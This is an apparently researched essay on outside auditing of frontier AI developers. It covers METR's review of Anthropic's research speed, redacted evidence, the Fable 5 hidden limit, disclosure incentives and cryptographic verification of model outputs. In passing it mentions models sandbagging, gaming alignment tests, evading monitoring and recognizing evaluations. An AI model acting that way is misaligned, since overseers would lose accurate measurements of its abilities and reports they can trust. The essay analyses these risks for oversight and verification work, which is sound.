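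*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would state the audit's AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 (lowest) to AAL-4 (highest). At AAL-1, they would examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they would check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

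With such levels, readers would know how much confidence an audit can support, which they can't learn from the word "audit" alone. METR's October 20 review would not count as an audit in this sense, because the reviewers assessed Anthropic's account without checking it against the underlying records. The records matter, since Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search for hacking incidents only while collecting transcripts for METR.

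Under some proposals, companies would no longer set the terms of outside evaluations. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post from an advocacy group, urges the US Congress to require periodic assessments of whole companies. Assessors would see internal models and confidential information about how the company uses and protects them, and the company could not approve or reject the final report. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits, but no US federal law requires them.

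### Objections and replies

One objection is that each outsider with access to an unreleased model or to training secrets is another person from whom an attacker could steal them. The concern is realistic, as METR (2026) reports two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial costs. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

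Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting who sees what. METR (2026) lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output. It refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation, and keeps a separate secret copy of its code for each evaluation. Working on the company's own equipment, as under Anthropic's new terms, should reduce the risk further because less material has to leave the company's systems, but it also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company.

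Expense and staff time are weaker objections for the largest developers. Deep evaluations take up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to set up access and explain internal systems, often just before a launch. But a document review needs little more than the documents and someone to answer questions. Funding for evaluators is also growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the planned spending on Accenture's work is far larger. Smaller developers may find it harder to spare either the money or the staff, which is one reason to match the depth of an audit to the risk.

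The objection that outside evaluators depend on the company is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent or large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The essay responds to a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, METR has no legal powers and works under an agreement with Anthropic.

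Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could leave the project without METR disclosing it, and METR held back on some unflattering claims. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a pilot, but they mean readers can't treat the absence of criticism in the report as a sign that there was nothing to criticize.

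The best reply to the charge of dependence is that METR still publishes findings companies would rather not see. For example, it harshly criticized the August risk report when Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism. This is good evidence that METR is willing to criticize and that Anthropic, at least in that case, was willing to let it. It does not show what would happen if a negative report might delay an important product. In that situation, only a legal right of access, or funding and appointments outside the company's control, would protect an evaluator.

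The shortage of qualified assessors limits all of these proposals. Few people outside the leading companies have run evaluations of frontier models, and many of those people know each other. Access alone doesn't solve the shortage. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Supporters of auditing can reply that steady demand would lead more people to train as assessors, as it did in accounting.

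Adding auditors would help less without an agreed way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject, and it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Auditors have to rely on judgment, just as the company does. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that other researchers can dispute the judgment and work out better standards.

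## What companies keep secret, and the trade-off with publication

Publishing the evidence about risk, as Cotra wants, would let more people check a developer's judgment. But some of that evidence would also help rivals, criminals or future models that learn from published text, so developers withhold part of it. The law allows redactions for several of these reasons. For each gap in a card, a reader has to decide whether the reason for it is good and how much of the conclusion depends on the missing part.

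### What developers withhold and why

| Material | Reason to withhold it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and details of research speed | Rivals could copy them | The company, and possibly the public |
| Details of biology and hacking tests | Criminals could use them | The public |
| Test questions | They could leak into training data and spoil later scores | Everyone who relies on the test |
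| Details of monitoring | Users or models could learn to evade it | The public, but also a company whose monitoring is weak |

The case for secrecy is strongest for biology and hacking. If experts and a model together produced a workable plan for a weapon, nobody should publish it, and the danger would not fade in a year or two. But an attacker would gain little from knowing how many experts took part, how they rated the model, or which rating would have changed the verdict. If a card omits these details, the reason is probably something other than security, such as haste or a wish to keep the verdict flexible.

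Secret test questions make scores more reliable, because a model can't have memorized the answers. But outsiders can't tell whether the questions are fair or the official answers are right. Once a test is retired, a leak can't spoil later scores, so its owner could publish any questions that are harmless in themselves.

It is harder to judge whether companies should keep the details of their monitoring secret. Someone who knows which requests a filter misses can send those requests, and a model could learn the same thing if a description of the filter ended up in its training data. But secrecy also hides poor monitoring. Anthropic's public August risk report leaves out the examples that worried METR, and whatever the reason for the cuts, they made the company look better.

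A company's training methods are its most valuable secret, and they are often part of the evidence about risk. In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain why Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models. If AI had done much of the research behind the jump, that would have been a warning sign. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's answer. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also what "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal the research. Other evidence on this question will often have the same problem, since it is hard to explain a model's improvement without revealing the methods behind it.

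A reader can separate reasons that protect the public from those that protect the company by asking whether the company would still withhold the material if it had no competitors. It would still have to keep a weapon plan secret, but it could publish a training method without losing anything. The answer is less clear when the company believes that faster AI research is itself dangerous, because anything that speeds up its competitors would then add to the danger. One redaction can then protect both the public and the company's lead. Anthropic relies on this kind of reason in the most important case so far.

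### METR's assessment of research speed

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

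Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence on whether progress has sped up is a trend in Anthropic's capability index. Scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A skeptical reader who had only the index could therefore believe that progress had hardly sped up. METR's conclusion is firmer because METR also saw nonpublic evidence.

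Secrecy about unreleased models also affects the estimated trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 in the card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to about 1.9 when newer internal models were included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

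METR's estimate of AI's share is more subjective. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and attributed roughly 80% of the increase in speed to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI did cause 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

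### Two statements about a factor of two

Small differences around a factor of two matter because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a sustained doubling of its pace. Brinsa compares the statements in the public and private versions of the August risk report:

| Source | Statement about the speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Public report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
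| Private report, central estimate | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Private report, on the uncertainty | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | 1.97, based on one leading indicator |

The public statement is consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it isn't false. But someone who read "not yet" could reasonably imagine a factor of 1.5, and would not learn that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have published the range without revealing anything about its methods, so its concern about helping rivals is a weak reason for omitting it.

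METR separately reviewed the report's section on automated research. It rated the risk low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she writes that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already.

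Anthropic could reply that, by METR's figures, the factor from AI alone is slightly below two. METR's range is wide enough to allow a factor above or below two. If the overall pace had tripled and AI had caused 80% of the increase, the factor from AI would be 2.6. If the pace had risen by only 30%, with the same share due to AI, it would be about 1.24.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but most of the best evidence for them was redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content.

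There is a serious argument for these redactions: a rival could learn from metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning which methods work, and a faster rival would add to the risk METR was investigating. But competitors can already learn from the main conclusion that using AI for research is worthwhile. The redactions also go beyond methods. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that could stop research from speeding up further. METR reports finding no bottleneck that would do so. Readers who want to know whether progress will keep accelerating need that analysis more than almost anything else in the assessment.

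Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to combine it. But additional readers help most when evidence is ambiguous, because an outside economist or a researcher at another company might see an explanation that both teams missed. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

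Redaction also makes simplified accounts of an assessment harder to correct. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's narrower claim covers only well-specified tasks. It is still unknown how far the gains extend to open-ended work, and outsiders have little evidence to help them find out.

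### Parliament asks for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. He gave the company a week to hand it over or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), by Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gives one general reason for all the redactions to METR's report: the information is commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

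In a letter with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this doesn't rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also writes that Anthropic's reasoning adds to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

The reason Anthropic gave is a weaker basis for refusing Byrne's second request. A committee doesn't train AI models, so a confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked. Anthropic could still object that every copy adds to the risk of a leak, and that other parliaments would ask for copies too. As of December 5, the request was still open. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, although he also praises the company for allowing the investigation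 at all.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

A company can also keep secrets from its model's users. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A paragraph in its 300-page system card disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Critics objected to the paragraph within hours of the release, Fortune (2026) reports.

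Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives more examples of affected tasks, including debugging AI code and optimizing neural network design. Users were unhappy about paying for deliberately worse answers. Dean Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI, called the lack of notice to users "shockingly hostile".

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the limit itself. In a second report from Fortune (2026), he argues that a company that wants to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier does not advance. Anthropic had done roughly the opposite by limiting customers while its staff kept using Claude models for their research. Howard's argument is useful for judging any restriction that a company justifies by the dangers of fast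 progress, because a restriction that slows only other people's research also protects the company's lead.

By June 11, Anthropic had agreed to alert users when the restriction applied, though it kept the restriction itself. The card had worked as it should, because its disclosure allowed outsiders to object, but it didn't help people who had used the model without reading it.

### Why a hidden limit spoils outside tests

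Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks in AI research. The model can solve 80% of them, but a hidden limit affects 40 tasks and cuts its success on those to 30%. It solves 48 of the 60 unaffected tasks and 12 of the 40 affected ones, so the evaluator reports a score of 60% without knowing that the limit lowered it. If the limit were visible, the evaluator could report the two groups separately or ask the developer to switch the limit off.

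The error makes the model look less dangerous, because the limit weakens the model's ability to speed up AI research, which is what the evaluator wanted to measure. The developer's own staff may use a version without the limit. If so, an outside test would appear to support a verdict of low risk without having tested the version that poses the risk.

A hidden limit also looks like sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. An evaluator who compares matched tasks and finds worse results on AI research can't tell whether the model is holding back, which would be an alarming sign of misalignment, or the developer has weakened its answers, which would be an ordinary product decision. Even researchers who study model behavior could publish a false alarm or mistake real sandbagging for a developer's limit.

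Such a limit may affect few users, but WinBuzzer (2026) points out that the affected sessions are concentrated among people who test what frontier models can do. When a researcher reruns a benchmark, the limit could affect most of the tasks.

An outsider could look for a hidden limit by writing each task in two versions, one that mentions AI development and one that doesn't. At the usual 5% significance level, about 80 tasks in each version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 60%. The same chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 76% requires about 1,700 tasks in each version, so a developer that weakened answers only slightly could go undetected in most outside tests.

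The main argument for hiding a limit is that people who can see it can learn to get around it by rewording a request until the warning disappears. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the limit concerns weapons, but even then the developer can tell evaluators about it in confidence.

### When silence pays

Economists have a simple model of when companies reveal bad news, which goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose three AI companies have models with risks of 2, 5 and 8. Each company wants to look as safe as possible, and can either publish its true number or stay silent. Readers know the three numbers but not which company has which, so they assume that a silent company has the average risk of all the silent ones.

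If publishing is free, silence breaks down step by step:

1. While all three are silent, readers assign each a risk of 5. The company at 2 looks better if it publishes, so it does.
2. The two silent companies now have an average of 6.5. The company at 5 looks better if it publishes, so it does too.
3. Only the company at 8 is left, and readers can work out its number without being told.

Now suppose that publishing harms a company as much as a risk estimate 2 points higher would, for example because rivals learn from what it reveals. The safest company still publishes, since 2 + 2 = 4 is better than the 5 it would get by staying silent. The middle company stays silent, because publishing would give it 5 + 2 = 7, which is worse than 6.5. Only the safest company publishes, so readers overestimate the middle company's risk by 1.5 points and underestimate the worst company's by the same amount.

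This result depends partly on what readers expect. If they already expect the middle company to publish, they take silence to mean 8, so the company does better by publishing, which leaves it at 7. When the penalty for publishing is 2 points, publishing and silence are both stable outcomes, and habit can decide between them. In this example, the middle company publishes whatever readers expect if the penalty is below 1.5 points, and never publishes if it is above 3.

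A legal duty to publish can lead developers to disclose more than the law requires, because readers come to expect disclosure. Comparing each new card with the previous one can have the same effect. If readers treat an unexplained gap as bad news, the developer has more reason to fill it.

The model works less well for AI than for, say, product warranties. It assumes that companies either tell the truth or stay silent, but only the developer can check many of the claims in a system card, so a company at 8 might publish a card that makes it look like a 5. The model also assumes that each company knows its own number. But a missing result may mean that nobody ran the test, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to run it.

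Readers can also infer less from a company's decision to withhold information when publishing it would do the company serious harm. Anthropic would have a reason to redact its training metrics whether they were alarming or reassuring, so readers can learn little about the risk from the redactions alone. METR's judgment is more informative because METR saw the redacted material.

### Flawed cards and missing cards

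Critics can also change a company's incentives. Suppose reviewers attack every mistake in a published card but ignore companies that publish nothing, and this raises the penalty for publishing from 2 points to 3.5. The middle company would then never publish, because its score would be 8.5, worse than if readers assumed it was the riskiest. Even the safest company might stop publishing, because if all three stayed silent, readers would give it a 5, which is better than the 5.5 it would get by publishing.

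If reviewers instead left the penalty for publishing at 2 but added a point to the risk they assigned to silent companies, the middle company would publish, because its score would be 7, lower than the 7.5 it would get by staying silent. This is the argument against treating a flawed card more harshly than a missing one, since doing so hurts the companies that reveal the most and teaches the others to reveal less.

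Anthropic's August risk report is a practical test of the argument. In it, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months and raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report. Outsiders might never have found the gap, and a company that cared only about its reputation could have fixed it quietly.

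Mowshowitz responded roughly as the argument recommends. He was grateful that Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and on balance the report moderately improved his view of the company, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Critics can also judge a mistake harshly without rewarding companies for staying silent, if they ask in the same review whether other developers have looked for similar gaps and what they found.

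Leniency has a limit, though, because a misleading card can create false confidence, whereas a reader who finds no card knows that the evidence is missing. It makes sense to be more forgiving of a mistake that the company reported itself, because outsiders want more of that kind of information. A summary that is more reassuring than the results deserves less leniency because it makes the whole card less useful.

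### Why cards may get worse

Some people who study system cards expect them to get worse by default. As AI speeds up research, companies will have more secrets in their training methods and will guard them more closely, so more of the argument in a card will rest on private information. Faster releases leave developers less time to test the final version of a model and leave outsiders less time to read the card before the next one comes out. AI systems may also write more of the cards before they can do it well.

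The most worrying reason is that a company's incentive to mislead grows with the risk its model poses. If a model were so dangerous that an honest card would prompt a government to stop its release, the company would have the most to lose by being honest at the time the public most needed accurate information. The company might also want to avoid alarming its own staff or foreign governments.

Other forces work in the opposite direction. AI can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than a human team. Companies may put more work into cards as more people rely on them, and governments, rivals and evaluators will have more reason to find mistakes.

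The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Periodic risk reports have revealed mistakes that earlier cards did not mention, but companies no longer publish some of the most important evidence about research speed. Readers could follow the trend by counting how many of the results behind each new card's main conclusions an outsider can examine. Page counts would not show the change, because a card can get longer while leaving out the decisive evidence.

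### Between publication and secrecy

Publishing everything and publishing nothing are not the only choices. Four methods let outsiders rely on evidence that they can't fully see:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction statement | Whether an evaluator's findings depend on withheld material | Whether other experts would read that material the same way |
| Full copy for a regulator | That a public body can examine the withheld evidence | Whether that body understands it and acts on it |
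| Test inside trusted hardware | That a certain test ran on a certain model | Whether the test was good and customers get the same model |
| Cryptographic proof | That a certain model produced a certain answer | Whether that model is safe |

Redaction statements are the easiest disclosure to make. In its risk report on four AI companies earlier this year, METR stated that it had noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers can treat most of the public report as complete. Readers of the November assessment, by contrast, learned from its redaction statement that most of the best evidence was missing.

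An evaluator can say more if it has read both the public and unredacted versions of a report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, covers both Anthropic's argument and the redactions the company made for the public version. METR later noted that it had seen five passages missing from the public text. Ideally, an evaluator would also state whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, since this would help readers a great deal and rarely help a rival company.

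Giving a regulator an unredacted copy makes sense when publication is the only real danger. It also lets someone without commercial ties to the developer judge whether the redactions were necessary. But the regulator needs technical staff to interpret training metrics, and the public learns nothing if the regulator stays silent. The regulator could at least say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

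Commercial secrets in AI lose value quickly, so a company could also promise to publish redacted research metrics after a year or two. They would come too late to affect the release they concern, but they would show whether the company and its evaluators had judged similar evidence well. Evidence about weapons would have to stay secret for longer.

### Tests inside trusted hardware

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that better reports alone wouldn't be enough for outsiders to confirm that the system an inspector tested is the one they are using, or that the published transcript is complete. By comparison, companies can now build operating systems reproducibly, so that each component has a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component.

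Trusted hardware could do something similar for AI tests. It uses a chip with a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer loads the model into this area, and the evaluator loads the test. The chip runs the test on the model and signs a record containing the fingerprints of the model and the test program. In a well-designed setup, the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions.

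This would help with two of the reasons for secrecy, since the training results and the test questions could both stay under their owners' control. It would also settle which snapshot the evaluator tested, if the service for customers reports a fingerprint too. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. Using the chip also doesn't show whether the test was good or whether the model recognized it as a test.

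Governments may want such checks for more than system cards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) survey ways to verify that countries are following agreed rules on AI. One possible rule is that a country may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated the model's risks to international security. The survey lists unsolved research problems, so a developer can't yet buy a complete verification system.

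### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. It works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced it.
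3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a compact kind of proof that can hide inputs such as the model's weights. A provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof for the expensive one. An attacker who altered the answer on its way to the customer would fail for the same reason.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's tests of the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. On one H100, a common AI chip, the system can prove about 110 tokens per second. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer needs about 17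 seconds to check it.

Proving the answers takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as generating them normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proofs for an evaluation with 10,000 requests of that size would total about 188 gigabytes and take about 47 hours to check. That is feasible for an important test of short questions. But proving a single hacking attempt with a budget of 100 million tokens would keep one chip busy for more than ten days, even if longer tasks were no harder to prove.

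A spot check would take much less work. The developer could publish the commitment in the system card, the evaluator could ask for proofs on a random sample of its requests, and customers could do the same later. If the provider can't tell in advance which requests people will check, it risks getting caught whenever it substitutes another model. If it did so for 5% of requests, checking 60 at random would catch it with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

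The proof covers the model rather than the whole product. It doesn't show what the classifiers do or whether the model is safe. For Fable 5, a proof would have exposed a secret switch to a weaker model. If a hidden instruction had made the same model give a worse answer, the customer could have noticed only by checking the full prompt that the proof covers.

People also have to place some trust in the software. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol has the security properties it needs, and one of the two proof-checking programs is also written in Lean. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them. The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee. A fault there should not make the checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information or prevent the provider from proving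 a true answer.

Some verification methods need less computation than a zkSNARK. Privacy-preserving computation lets a provider process a prompt without seeing it, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two ways to use this protection to verify the answer as well. The two methods give different levels of assurance, and both have limitations. They may suit a customer who wants some evidence that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper model but doesn't need the strength of a zkSNARK.

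Researchers have also used zero-knowledge proofs for whole test results, so that the owner of a secret model can prove it reached a given score on a given test without revealing the weights. Such a proof would rule out an invented score, but the owner could still have trained the model on the test questions or published only its best results.

None of these technical methods would have replaced METR's access to Anthropic. Much of METR's evidence came from interviews, training metrics and forecasts, and a cryptographic proof can't show whether a researcher's account is accurate or whether hiring explains part of a speed-up. Someone outside the company has to see that kind of evidence and be free to disagree with the company about it.
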